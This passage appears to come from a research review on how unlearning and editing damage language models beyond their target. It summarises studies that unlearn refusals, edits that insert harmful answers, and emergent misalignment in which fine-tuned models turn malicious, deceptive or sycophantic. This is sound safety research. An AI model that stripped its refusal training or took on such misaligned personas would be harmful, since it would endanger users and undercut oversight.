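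A language model then reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly, describes what they have in common and gives the feature a subject label. Kassem and colleagues trained the crosscoders on about 200 million tokens of general text, so MNEME needs no access to the forget set. They applied RMU to three models and compared the labels with the MMLU categories in which scores had fallen. Accuracy was 96% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 98% for Zephyr-7B and 92% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 47% for random guessing. Asking GPT-4o which subjects sounded related to the target also did much worse than MNEME.

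The last result would be important if it held up, because it would mean that damage extends to subjects with no obvious link to the target. It is hard to know how much weight to give it, because the accuracy depends on how large a drop counts as damage and the paper's scoring is puzzling. In a related test on a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, random guessing has a precision of 100%, meaning it never named an undamaged category. That would normally happen only if every category was damaged, but then MNEME's precision on the same test would also be 100%, not the reported 91.5%. The abstract also gives the accuracy as "up to 95%", lower than two of the three figures in the results.

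Even an accurate prediction would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. MNEME shows which features unlearning weakened, but not whether the original model used the same feature for both the target and the damaged subject, or whether losing that feature caused the damage. Kassem and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. They suggest that accuracy was lowest for the largest model because its representations are more entangled, but the smallest model didn't have the highest accuracy, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

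### Side effects of forgetting Harry Potter

A harmless target makes it easier to examine what such a drop means. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, using text in which generic expressions replaced names and terms specific to the books. They then had the model continue passages related to the books, and GPT-4 graded how familiar each continuation seemed with the Harry Potter world. A clear and specific reference scored 1, a typical theme such as wizards 0.2, and anything less 0.

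In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the same measure to five neighbouring subjects, with 45 to 50 passages on each: English mythology, the making of the Harry Potter films, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and Dungeons & Dragons. Familiarity fell in four and was unchanged in the other. The significant losses included English mythology and the making of the films.

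The film result is not very surprising, since a passage about making the films is partly about Harry Potter. The mythology result is more interesting. The model might have stored Merlin and Dumbledore together, so that removing Dumbledore also affected Merlin. But the training also rewarded generic words in place of specific names, and the familiarity measure depends mostly on specific names, so a model that had learned to write vaguely about wizards would score lower on mythology without forgetting any of it.

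Lynch and colleagues raise this concern about measuring the target knowledge itself. In their tests, the unlearned model answered Harry Potter trivia questions about as well as the original. If the target knowledge was largely still there, its removal can hardly explain the drop in mythology. A change in what the model tends to write explains both results better.

### Shared knowledge or a shared trigger

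RMU's damage to virology could have a similar cause. If RMU turns words from the forget set into triggers, as Dang and colleagues argue, the model fails at introductory virology because the subject uses the same words as hazardous virology. Alternatively, the model may store the two kinds of knowledge together, so removing one removes part of the other.

The way the answers fail suggests a trigger rather than missing knowledge. Ko and colleagues had the answers graded separately for accuracy, fluency and other qualities on a scale of 1 to 5. On RMU's latent prompts, accuracy fell from 4.73 to 1.03 and fluency from 4.63 to 1.05. Missing knowledge would not easily explain the drop in fluency, since a person who had never studied virology could still write a grammatical sentence about it. When asked how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, the RMU model produced a string of unconnected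 words and symbols, although the question needs little specialist knowledge.

Other methods fail in ways that match their training. LLMU teaches a model to give unrelated answers to harmful questions, and its answers to harmless latent prompts were also often unrelated, though still fluent (relevance 1.07, fluency 2.69). Asked how to keep teeth healthy, one model wrote about people who eat raw fish. In both cases, the model seems to apply to harmless questions what it learned to do with harmful ones.

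The answers that survive RMU are of near-normal quality, which is also consistent with a trigger that either fires or does not. A loss of shared knowledge might produce more middling answers, with some facts missing. This is weak evidence at best, because the questions the model still answered well may have been further from virology.

RMU's design suggests that it probably blocks access to hazardous knowledge rather than deleting it. The method leaves every layer after the chosen one unchanged, so any virology knowledge in those layers' weights is still there, but the scrambled hidden states no longer retrieve it. Li and colleagues argue that the knowledge isn't merely hidden, because simple classifiers trained on the hidden states of CUT models could identify the right answers only slightly more often than chance. But these classifiers use only hidden states, so they would also fail if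 the knowledge were intact in the weights and the model never retrieved it.

A trigger is compatible with one kind of entanglement, overlap in activations. Training on one set of papers affects other texts only if their hidden states at the edited layers resemble those of the papers. The damage is therefore some evidence that the model represents hazardous and introductory virology similarly at those layers. The similarity could be as general as both being about viruses and needn't include any particular fact, just as the overlap between two people named Vladimir in GPT-J's first layer came from the name.

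None of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations, because the adjacent prompts both use words from the forget set and ask about its subject. A better test would use questions with only one of these properties. "A virology textbook has 12 chapters of 30 pages each. How many pages does it have?" contains the word "virology" but requires no knowledge of it. A question about why people catch more colds in winter, phrased without technical terms, requires some of the knowledge but uses few of the words. If the trigger account is right, an RMU model should tend to fail the textbook question and answer the one about colds correctly. If the knowledge is shared, it should do the reverse.

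The models tested here also date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 34 billion parameters, so larger and newer ones may behave differently. To study whether storage matters at all, it helps to have models that differ in how separately they store their subjects, so Wybitul and colleagues trained their own before applying RMU.

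## Effects on refusal and other trained dispositions

Besides knowledge and skills, a model has dispositions, which are trained tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as refusing harmful requests. A model could have learned to refuse in at least two ways: as a separate habit for each subject, such as hacking or fraud, or as one general habit of declining whatever it recognises as harmful. If the habit is general, unlearning it for one subject should weaken it for the others.

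In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) made Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B unlearn their refusals in one domain, then measured each model's refusals in seven domains.

### Refusals lost outside the target

The forget set here contains refusals instead of facts. In one run the target was cybersecurity. In the other it was "safety", by which Mushtaq and colleagues mean physical safety. Another language model graded the answers. These are the percentages of prompts that each model refused:

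| Test domain | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity run | Mistral, safety run | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity run | Qwen, safety run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
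| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |

Targeting cybersecurity hardly changed most other scores, but Mistral lost 30 points in safety, and Qwen lost seven points in safety and ten on sensitive content. Mistral's drop on the 200-question bias test amounts to four answers.

Targeting safety lowered the scores in every other domain in both models. Mistral's scores fell by about 57 points in both cybersecurity and safety. Because its cybersecurity score started lower, it lost 85% of its refusals there, compared with 61% in safety.

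The bias and toxicity scores don't measure refusal directly, because the grader judged whether an answer was biased or toxic. A typical bias question describes two people of different religions near a crime and asks who committed it, without giving any evidence, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that had only become more likely to give definite answers would name one of the two people and count as biased, even if its associations with each religion hadn't changed.

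Mistral's fall from 96.5% to 39.5% on bias may therefore come from a weaker tendency to withhold answers of any kind. Qwen's results also fit this explanation. On a test of needless refusals, it refused 51.5% of harmless prompts originally and 10.5% after the safety run. Such a general tendency would still be a shared mechanism, but it would not be specific to harm.

### Why targeting safety did more damage

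Unlearning safety refusals removed most of the cybersecurity refusals, but unlearning cybersecurity refusals had a much smaller effect on safety refusals. This was so even though Mistral's cybersecurity run removed 91% of its target refusals, a larger share than its safety run did. Overlap between the two domains' hidden states can't explain this asymmetry by itself, because a dot product is the same in both directions.

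Mushtaq and colleagues cite work by Andy Arditi and others, who found that a single direction in the hidden states can control refusal across many domains. A model might first recognise a particular kind of harm and then refuse through this shared direction. Unlearning would then affect refusal widely if it weakened the shared direction, and locally if it weakened only the recognition of one kind of harm. This could explain the results, but Mushtaq and colleagues did not check which of the two changed in either run.

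Differences between the two forget sets could also explain the asymmetry. They were about the same size, but the cybersecurity prompts were more uniform, while the safety prompts came from several public collections. The paper's appendix lists Do-Not-Answer as one of these collections, and the tests for privacy, medical and legal matters, and sensitive content all came from it too. Some of the damage in those three domains might reflect similar wording in the safety prompts and the tests. The cybersecurity test came from elsewhere, so the drop on that test needs another explanation.

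The safety run may also have targeted more than refusals. Its prompts include questions like whether to put a fork in a wall socket, which the original Qwen answered with a firm no and a warning about electric shock. Under the grader's instructions, a harmless answer to a harmful query counts as a refusal. If the forget set followed the same rule, unlearning penalised sensible warnings as well as refusals, which would probably affect more of the model's behaviour.

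Qwen's safety and cybersecurity runs also differed in method. After a lighter form of safety unlearning, the model lost its usual refusal wording but still declined. Asked about the fork, it returned a web server's "403 Forbidden" message, and it answered a similar question with a short program that returned the value False. Mushtaq and colleagues then used more extensive training for Qwen's safety run than for its cybersecurity run, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from the domain. Mistral's two runs used the same form of training.

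### Refusal and general skill

General skills barely changed. After the safety run, the MMLU score fell from 59.1% to 58.0% in Mistral and from 71.7% to 71.5% in Qwen. These small drops do not establish that a model stores refusal separately from knowledge, because Mushtaq and colleagues partly selected for them. They kept a checkpoint, meaning a saved stage of training, only if its score on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%. If refusal and skill had declined together later in training, the selected checkpoints would not show it.

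Selection can't account for the whole result, because such a checkpoint exists only if refusals fall well before exam knowledge does, so the two are at least partly separable. The selection rule also didn't guarantee that exam knowledge would be preserved. When Mushtaq and colleagues compared unlearning with ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers, the version of Qwen fine-tuned on safety lost 6.2 points on MMLU.

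The stopping point also affects how entangled the domains appear. During Qwen's safety run, the model's outputs in the other domains moved further from its original outputs as training went on. Stopping earlier would presumably have made the domains look more independent.

### Restoring the lost refusals

Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the safety run with a retain set of refusals from the other domains and some harmless prompts. They tried three mixtures and reported the best results.

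Recovery was uneven. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals returned to 69.5%, slightly above the original 67%, but its bias score rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%, regaining 30% of what it had lost. In Qwen, cybersecurity recovered from 13% to 55% and bias from 62% to 70%, while privacy did not recover at all. Mushtaq and colleagues conclude that retain data can largely restore the affected domains, which overstates the recovery in these figures.

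Fine-tuning with the same kind of retain data separated the domains much better. Mistral then refused only 27.7% of safety prompts but 99% of cybersecurity prompts, and scored 96% on bias. A model can therefore refuse at very different rates in different domains, but its original refusals may still have been entangled, because training on refusals in one domain can create new ones specific to it. This probably happened in cybersecurity, where the original refusal rate was only 67%.

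### Similar hidden states at layer 5

If shared structure determines where refusals are lost, the losses should be predictable from the original model. Mushtaq and colleagues took 200 prompts from each domain and recorded the hidden state at each prompt's last token in layer 5. They chose this layer because earlier work suggested that models do some of the computation behind refusal in their early-middle layers. They used these hidden states to derive one direction per domain, called a concept vector, and measured each vector's cosine similarity with the hidden states of prompts from the other domains.

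In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped broadly with every other domain. This matches the pattern of damage, but two interventions are too few to establish the "notable correlation" that Mushtaq and colleagues report. Any other difference between the safety and cybersecurity prompts, such as their variety, would fit the pattern just as well. Each run affects six other domains, but those six results are not independent tests because they depend on the same training run.

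It is also unclear what the vectors represent. The researchers computed each one by subtracting a mean from the hidden states and taking the direction along which the result varied most. If that was the mean of the domain's own prompts, as the notation suggests, the subtraction removed much of what the prompts have in common, so the direction could reflect something like their length or phrasing.

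A better test would target each of the seven domains in turn, with the same training method and equally varied prompts, and check how well similarity predicts the 42 effects on other domains.

### Edits that insert harmful content

Editing can also change a model's dispositions. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) found that a single ROME edit could make a model give many more unethical answers. Each edit gave the model a harmful answer to a harmful question, so the result doesn't show that any correction could have this effect, although their abstract describes the danger as one of injecting accurate information.

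The researchers edited the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and had GPT-4 judge its answers to other harmful questions, some on the same topic as the edit and some on different topics. Averaged over topics, the share of unethical answers changed as follows:

| Question set | Same topic as the edit | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| NicheHazardQA (6 topics) | 28.5% → 58.7% | 31.4% → 33.8% |
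| HarmfulQA (10 topics) | 21.7% → 24.8% | 21.9% → 22.2% |

Nearly all the damage is on the same topic as the edit, and much of it may be a direct effect of the edit rather than collateral damage. ROME attaches an edit to a subject, which here could be a phrase such as "hate speech and discrimination". Other questions on that topic often contain the same phrase, so they would have nearly the same key and receive most of the edit. HarmfulQA's topics are broad, such as history and culture, so its questions are less likely to share a phrase, and the increase there is only about three points.

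Hazra and colleagues emphasise the answers that turned from ethical to unethical. On other topics in NicheHazardQA, these averaged 14% of all answers, but about 12% turned from unethical to ethical, so the net change was small.

The results also vary widely between edits. With Gemma 7B, the rate of unethical answers about conspiracy theories rose from 4.2% to 36.2% after an edit on that topic, but the rate for weapons technology fell from 37.3% to 8.5% after an edit on that one. Each topic's figure comes from one randomly chosen edit, so we can't tell whether the topic or the edit caused the difference.

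General knowledge hardly changed in the edited Llama models, with MMLU scores between 46.6% and 46.9%. The study shows that harmful content inserted by an edit can affect answers to closely related questions, but it gives little evidence that one edit weakens a model's safety training in general.

### Safety scores after ordinary edits

Harmless edits are a better test of whether editing itself damages dispositions. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li and colleagues made ordinary CounterFact edits and concluded that even dozens of them can compromise a model's safety. Neither of their two tests measures refusal. TruthfulQA consists of multiple-choice questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, and in ToxiGen the model classifies statements as hateful or not.

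These are the scores for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B after ROME edits, with its MMLU scores for comparison:

| Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2% | 49.0% | 53.5% |
| 20 | 38.7% | 47.4% | 53.1% |
| 50 | 26.4% | 45.0% | 41.2% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 52.5% | 18.8% |

After 20 edits the changes are small. By the time TruthfulQA falls sharply, MMLU has fallen too. The drop in TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence of damage to a disposition, because the model may simply have become worse at answering questions.

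The ToxiGen scores are even harder to interpret. Several broken models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if some of the models gave one answer to every statement and the rest always gave the other. The unedited base version of Llama 2 scored 42.8%, no better than a model that always gives the same answer, so the test could hardly show that editing made it less safe.

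A fixed answer that happens to be right more than half the time would also explain why some scores rose after 100 edits, by which point Li and colleagues suggest that editing had disrupted the model's knowledge. The PMET results for the base Llama 2 are also doubtful because they are practically identical to the ROME results at every stage from 5 to 100 edits, which is probably an error.

The direct test would be to make harmless edits that leave the model's general skills intact, then count how many harmful requests it still refuses.

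### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Mushtaq and colleagues describe the spread of lost refusals as emergent misalignment, but the term usually means something stronger. Jan Betley and colleagues introduced it in 2025 after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. A model that answers dangerous questions has lost a safeguard, but that doesn't mean it gives harmful advice in response to harmless ones.

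Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, provide evidence that emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed a malicious wish to hurt or dominate people, or if it encouraged crime or unethical behaviour. They tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, not across the questions in general. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as it made the version with safety training. Since this model had few refusals to lose, losing them can't be necessary for emergent misalignment.

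Wang and colleagues also looked for the internal cause using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then changed the strength of each in turn to see which affected behaviour. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

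Wang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the refusal experiments. Mushtaq and colleagues observed that several behaviours changed together and that some hidden states were similar, whereas Wang and colleagues changed one internal feature and altered behaviour on many unrelated questions. Strongly amplifying the feature might have effects that it doesn't have in normal use, but weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, so the feature probably contributes to it.

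The misalignment, which came from training on insecure code, was easy to reverse. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1%, and training on 120 examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. A shared component could explain why training in one domain repaired behaviour in others. The repair in the refusal experiments was less complete, even though it used examples from the affected domains.

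However, no single feature controls every kind of misaligned behaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature related to sarcasm did cause factual errors.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, reach a similar conclusion from behaviour alone. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out questions from the domain of the training data. For each behaviour they computed

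shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase. When they trained models on the same prompts with good answers instead, the average shift was close to zero.

Many models with the same overall misalignment had different behavioural profiles, which is evidence against one component controlling all these behaviours. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on a standard eight-question test of misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Gemma 4 31B is an extreme case, with an average shift of 0.425 for deception and at most 0.066 for any other behaviour. Its starting rate of deception was high, so the deception shift corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination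 of model and dataset only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Refusal changed much less than the other behaviours. Averaged over the datasets, refusal rates moved by between −6.3 and +3.8 points. The two Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often after training, yet both had an overall misalignment shift of about 0.22. These results, together with those from the GPT-4o version that lacked refusal training but was not broadly misaligned, suggest that refusal and broader alignment can fail separately. Neuropsychologists give such separate failures more weight than joint ones. Here, however, the failures come from different models, and refusal may have changed more on particular prompts than the averages show.

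The same experiments are a fairer test of whether dispositions can change without losing skill, because Domingues and colleagues used one fixed training procedure and did not select checkpoints by exam score. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-largest misalignment shift, 0.306, and lost an average of 1.7 points across three tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. Ministral 3 14B had the largest shift, 0.565, but lost 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may come from reduced ability.

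## What predicts which knowledge is damaged

Researchers can test predictions about which knowledge will be damaged more easily on facts than on refusals, because they can compare thousands of pairs of facts and see which ones change together. Some proposed predictors use the model's internals, such as how similar two facts' gradients or hidden states are, while others use the training text, such as whether two facts appeared in the same passage. The two kinds of predictor often agree because the training text influences what the model stores, and only a few experiments can separate them.

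### Closeness to the target

The simplest predictor of damage is how close a fact is in subject to the target. TOFU tests this with questions about other invented authors, real authors and general world facts. In one run, Maini and colleagues made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 forget 10 of the 200 invented authors using Gradient Difference, which raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on samples from the retain set. ROUGE scores, which measure how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces, fell sharply on both the forget set and the other invented authors. They fell less on real authors and hardly changed on world facts.

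Knowledge of the other invented authors was damaged most, even though it was the only knowledge that training protected. That protection was limited because the method uses at most one retained question for each forgotten one, so five passes through the 200 forgotten questions cover at most 1,000 of the 3,800 retained ones.

Maini and colleagues take the ordering as a sign of knowledge entanglement. But besides being closer to the target than the real authors, the invented authors were learned differently. The model learned about all of them in one short round of fine-tuning, from questions that GPT-4 wrote to a single template, and about real authors in pretraining. If knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to damage, unlearning would damage knowledge of the invented authors most even if they had nothing more specific in common.

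Some evidence suggests that models lose knowledge learned in fine-tuning more easily. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares real faces and landmarks with invented ones in models that process images as well as text. During unlearning, performance collapsed much more quickly on the invented ones, which the models had learned in fine-tuning. This result concerns the targets of unlearning, but facts that disappear quickly as targets are probably also vulnerable when a neighbouring fact is the target. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, points out that fine-tuning on a small invented dataset itself lowers scores on TOFU's two sets of real-world questions, which makes the damage from unlearning hard to measure.

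The drop on real authors may not be a loss of knowledge. Maini and colleagues note that ROUGE can fall while the probability of the correct answer does not, citing real authors as an example. The ordering also disappears in some other runs, where the model writes gibberish and the scores for different groups overlap at very low values.

### Similar gradients

Closeness of subject is a human judgement, and a model may organise facts differently. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure that depends only on the model. For two facts x and y, each with a question q and an answer a, it is

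GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇P(aₓ|qₓ), ∇P(a_y|q_y) )

Here P(a|q) is the probability the model gives to the answer. Its gradient, ∇P, gives the rate at which that probability changes as each weight in the model increases. A small training step along x's gradient changes the probability of y's answer by roughly the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. Both answers become more likely if GradSim is positive, while the probability of y's answer stays about the same if GradSim is zero.

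Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on RippleEdits, using ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. For facts that should change with the edit, they measured how much more likely the correct new answer became and how often it appeared in 50 sampled answers. Both measures rose with GradSim, with correlations as high as 0.85. The points fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Some of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters. If so, GradSim would be worse at ranking the facts related to a single successful edit than the correlations suggest.

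These correlations are for wanted ripple effects. On facts that should have stayed the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability. They take this as confirmation that GradSim is relevant where knowledge is supposed to change, but it is a negative result for predicting collateral damage.

GradSim also seems to depend heavily on wording. It was very high between original facts and their negations, which share most of their words but need different answers. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". In Baichuan, a Chinese-English model, GradSim was near zero between the Chinese and English versions of the same fact, and edits made in one language seldom carried over to the other.

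### Similar hidden states

Baser and colleagues use a simpler measure, CLaRE, which is the cosine between two facts' hidden states:

CLaRE(x, y) = cos(hₓ, h_y)

CLaRE records each fact's hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, in the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important for recalling facts (layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL). In GPT-J, a hidden state takes up about 16 kilobytes, whereas a gradient takes up 24 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. Because hidden states are so small, CLaRE can compare every pair in a collection of 11,427 facts.

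To test both measures, Baser and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, edited one fact in each pair and measured how far the other shifted. They used two measures of the shift. One is the change in the log-probability of the original answer, in either direction. The other is the distance between the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens before and after the edit. The table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 when the most similar pairs are also the ones that shift most, all the way down the list. Each range covers five editing methods:

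| Model | Measure of the shift | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Log-probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | Raw scores | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | Raw scores | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 | Log-probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama 3 | Raw scores | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE did better in all 30 comparisons. Its average improvement over GradSim was 53% for GPT-2 XL, 41% for GPT-J and 93% for Llama 3. (The paper's text swaps the first two figures.)

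A likely reason is that gradients mix two things. For one weight matrix and one token, the gradient is the product of the matrix's input, h, and a vector δ showing which change in the output would favour the answer. The dot product of two gradients is then

(hₓ·h_y) × (δₓ·δ_y)

If the inputs have a cosine of 0.8 but the δ vectors have a cosine of 0.1, the gradients have a cosine of 0.08. A ROME edit moves another fact's value by a fraction that depends on the overlap between inputs, whether or not this makes that fact's answer more likely. The input cosine should therefore predict how far a fact's value moves, and the δ cosine should matter mainly for whether its answer becomes more or less likely. This would also explain why GradSim did better on wanted ripple effects, where the direction matters.

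The same reasoning limits what CLaRE's success can show. All five editing methods link keys to new values at or near the layers where CLaRE takes its hidden states. ROME's formula already implies that facts with similar keys will shift together. The high correlations confirm that the formula holds in practice, but they are weak evidence that two overlapping facts have any knowledge in common.

The correlations are also probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen pairs of facts, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a broad range of shifts in a trial with AlphaEdit. Among random pairs, most shifts would be small and hard to rank. For example, suppose a shift is the sum of a part that depends on similarity, with a standard deviation of 2, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary correlation between similarity and shift is then 2/√5, or 0.89. If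 the pairs vary less in similarity, so that the first part has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the effect of similarity is the same.

For Llama 3, the correlation with the shift in raw scores is 0.80 to 0.88 in the first analysis but 0.62 to 0.71 in a second, which the paper describes as using the same pairs. The paper does not explain the difference.

Neither measure of the shift is a count of wrong answers. The correlations with log-probability, which are lower in every model, are more relevant to damage because adding the same number to every raw score would produce a large shift without changing any probability.

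It is also unclear why two hidden states are similar. The collection has 6,140 subjects but only 212 prompt formats. In many of these formats the relation comes before the subject, as in "The place of burial of Audrey Hepburn is", so the hidden state at "Hepburn" also carries information about burial places. In GPT-J, the hidden state for Kate Winslet's citizenship has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of 1,257 other facts. One cluster contains 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links join facts about different subjects. Baser and colleagues see this as evidence of interference between subjects. But facts with the same prompt format and the same type of subject, such as film stars, could form such a cluster even if the model stored the facts about each person separately.

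Baser and colleagues say that their analysis is correlational and does not establish a causal mechanism. The same limitation would apply to any measure of existing overlap, including the variance entanglement score that Wybitul and colleagues use for whole subjects, unless researchers also change the overlap and check whether the damage changes.

### Facts learned in the same passage

Two facts might overlap because the model learned them from the same passage. Researchers can rarely check this for pretrained knowledge, so in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models invented facts and varied only the training text.

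Their main dataset has 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 invented people, written in three versions. In the first, each fact has its own short texts. In the second, a paragraph covers everything about one person, and each sentence combines several facts. The third also has a paragraph per person but gives each fact its own sentence. All versions include three paraphrases of each text.

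Wu and colleagues then had the models unlearn 100 random facts using two methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to make more errors on the forget set. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. For each method, they used either one or three new wordings of every fact.

They ran each method at many strengths and plotted the share of retained knowledge left against the share of target knowledge left. The area under this curve is 1 if the model loses all the target knowledge before any other knowledge, and 0.5 if it loses both at the same rate. These are the ranges over the four combinations of method and wording:

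| Training text | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate text for each fact | 0.62–0.72 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| A paragraph per person, facts merged | 0.49–0.56 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.54–0.58 |
| A paragraph per person, a sentence per fact | 0.60–0.69 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.56–0.59 |

With merged facts, the scores were close to 0.5, so unlearning was hardly selective. Giving each fact its own sentence reversed most of this effect in Llama 2, more than half in Gemma 2 and about a quarter in Qwen 3.

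Both paragraph versions put the facts about a person in the same passage, so appearing together can't explain the difference in their results. The versions differ in how closely the wording ties the facts together. A merged sentence might give a man's birth year, birthplace and job, so the model learns each in the context of the others. However, the texts Wu and colleagues used for unlearning and testing also have one fact per sentence, so models trained on such sentences may have done better partly because the wording matched.

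The experiment doesn't show whether the damage falls on facts from the same paragraph as the target, because the score combines all the retained facts. When Wu and colleagues took the models trained on merged paragraphs and made them forget everything about ten people, the scores rose to between 0.55 and 0.60. None of the retained facts came from those people's paragraphs, yet unlearning was still less selective than with separate texts. The invented people are related, so their paragraphs share some names, which might explain part of the remaining damage.

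How well a model has learned a fact also matters. With separate texts and one wording per fact, Gemma 2 scored between 0.57 and 0.66. Three wordings of the target facts lowered this to between 0.52 and 0.60, and three wordings of the retained facts raised it to between 0.65 and 0.70. More wordings also meant more exposure to each fact, so the variety itself may not be the cause. Some facts may survive because the model learned them better, even if they overlap with the target as much as others do. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' idea that a fact with a wide margin can withstand more interference.

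Wu and colleagues suggest that merged wording leads a model to store all the facts about a person in one representation. They did not look inside the models to check this, and they leave the mechanism to future work. They do have good evidence that the form of the training text affects the damage, because each version contained the same facts.

### Facts in both the forget set and the retain set

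Overlap is stronger when the same fact is in both sets. *DUSK* tests this with 120 invented professors and five documents written in different styles. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear nowhere else. The task is to unlearn the first document but keep the facts about the 60 shared professors.

The 2025 version of the paper gives these scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The columns for facts use ROUGE, and the last column is an average over six general tests:

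| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the retained documents | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Trained without the first document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

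The second row is the ideal result. Under eight of the nine methods tested, facts in all five documents lost more relative to this ideal than facts found only in the retained documents. Under RMU, the losses were about equal. One might have expected the shared facts to lose less, since the model had seen them in five documents and the others in only one.

But the shared facts are part of the forget set, so unlearning trains the model directly against them. The model can therefore lose them even if different facts aren't linked. *DUSK* attributes some of the damage to entangled representations, but it measures only the models' outputs.

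Facts found only in the retained documents are better evidence of spreading damage, because the professors they describe never appear in the forget set. Scores on these facts were 18% to 40% below the ideal, while scores on general skills were at most 12% below it. The pattern is the same in TOFU, and the same objection applies, since the model learned about all the professors in the same round of fine-tuning. The researchers also ended each run once the score on these facts fell below 70, so the drop of at least 17% partly results from the stopping rule.

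### The same text with different damage

The order of training also affects the damage, so shared text alone does not determine it. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) put Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters through identical training stages in different orders, then unlearned the same material with methods that use only the forget set. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, varied by more than 20% between orders.

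So the damage also depends on the state training leaves the model in, which needn't involve entanglement between arithmetic and the target. For example, a model might lose arithmetic more easily simply because it learned arithmetic last, or because it went through a lot of other training afterwards.

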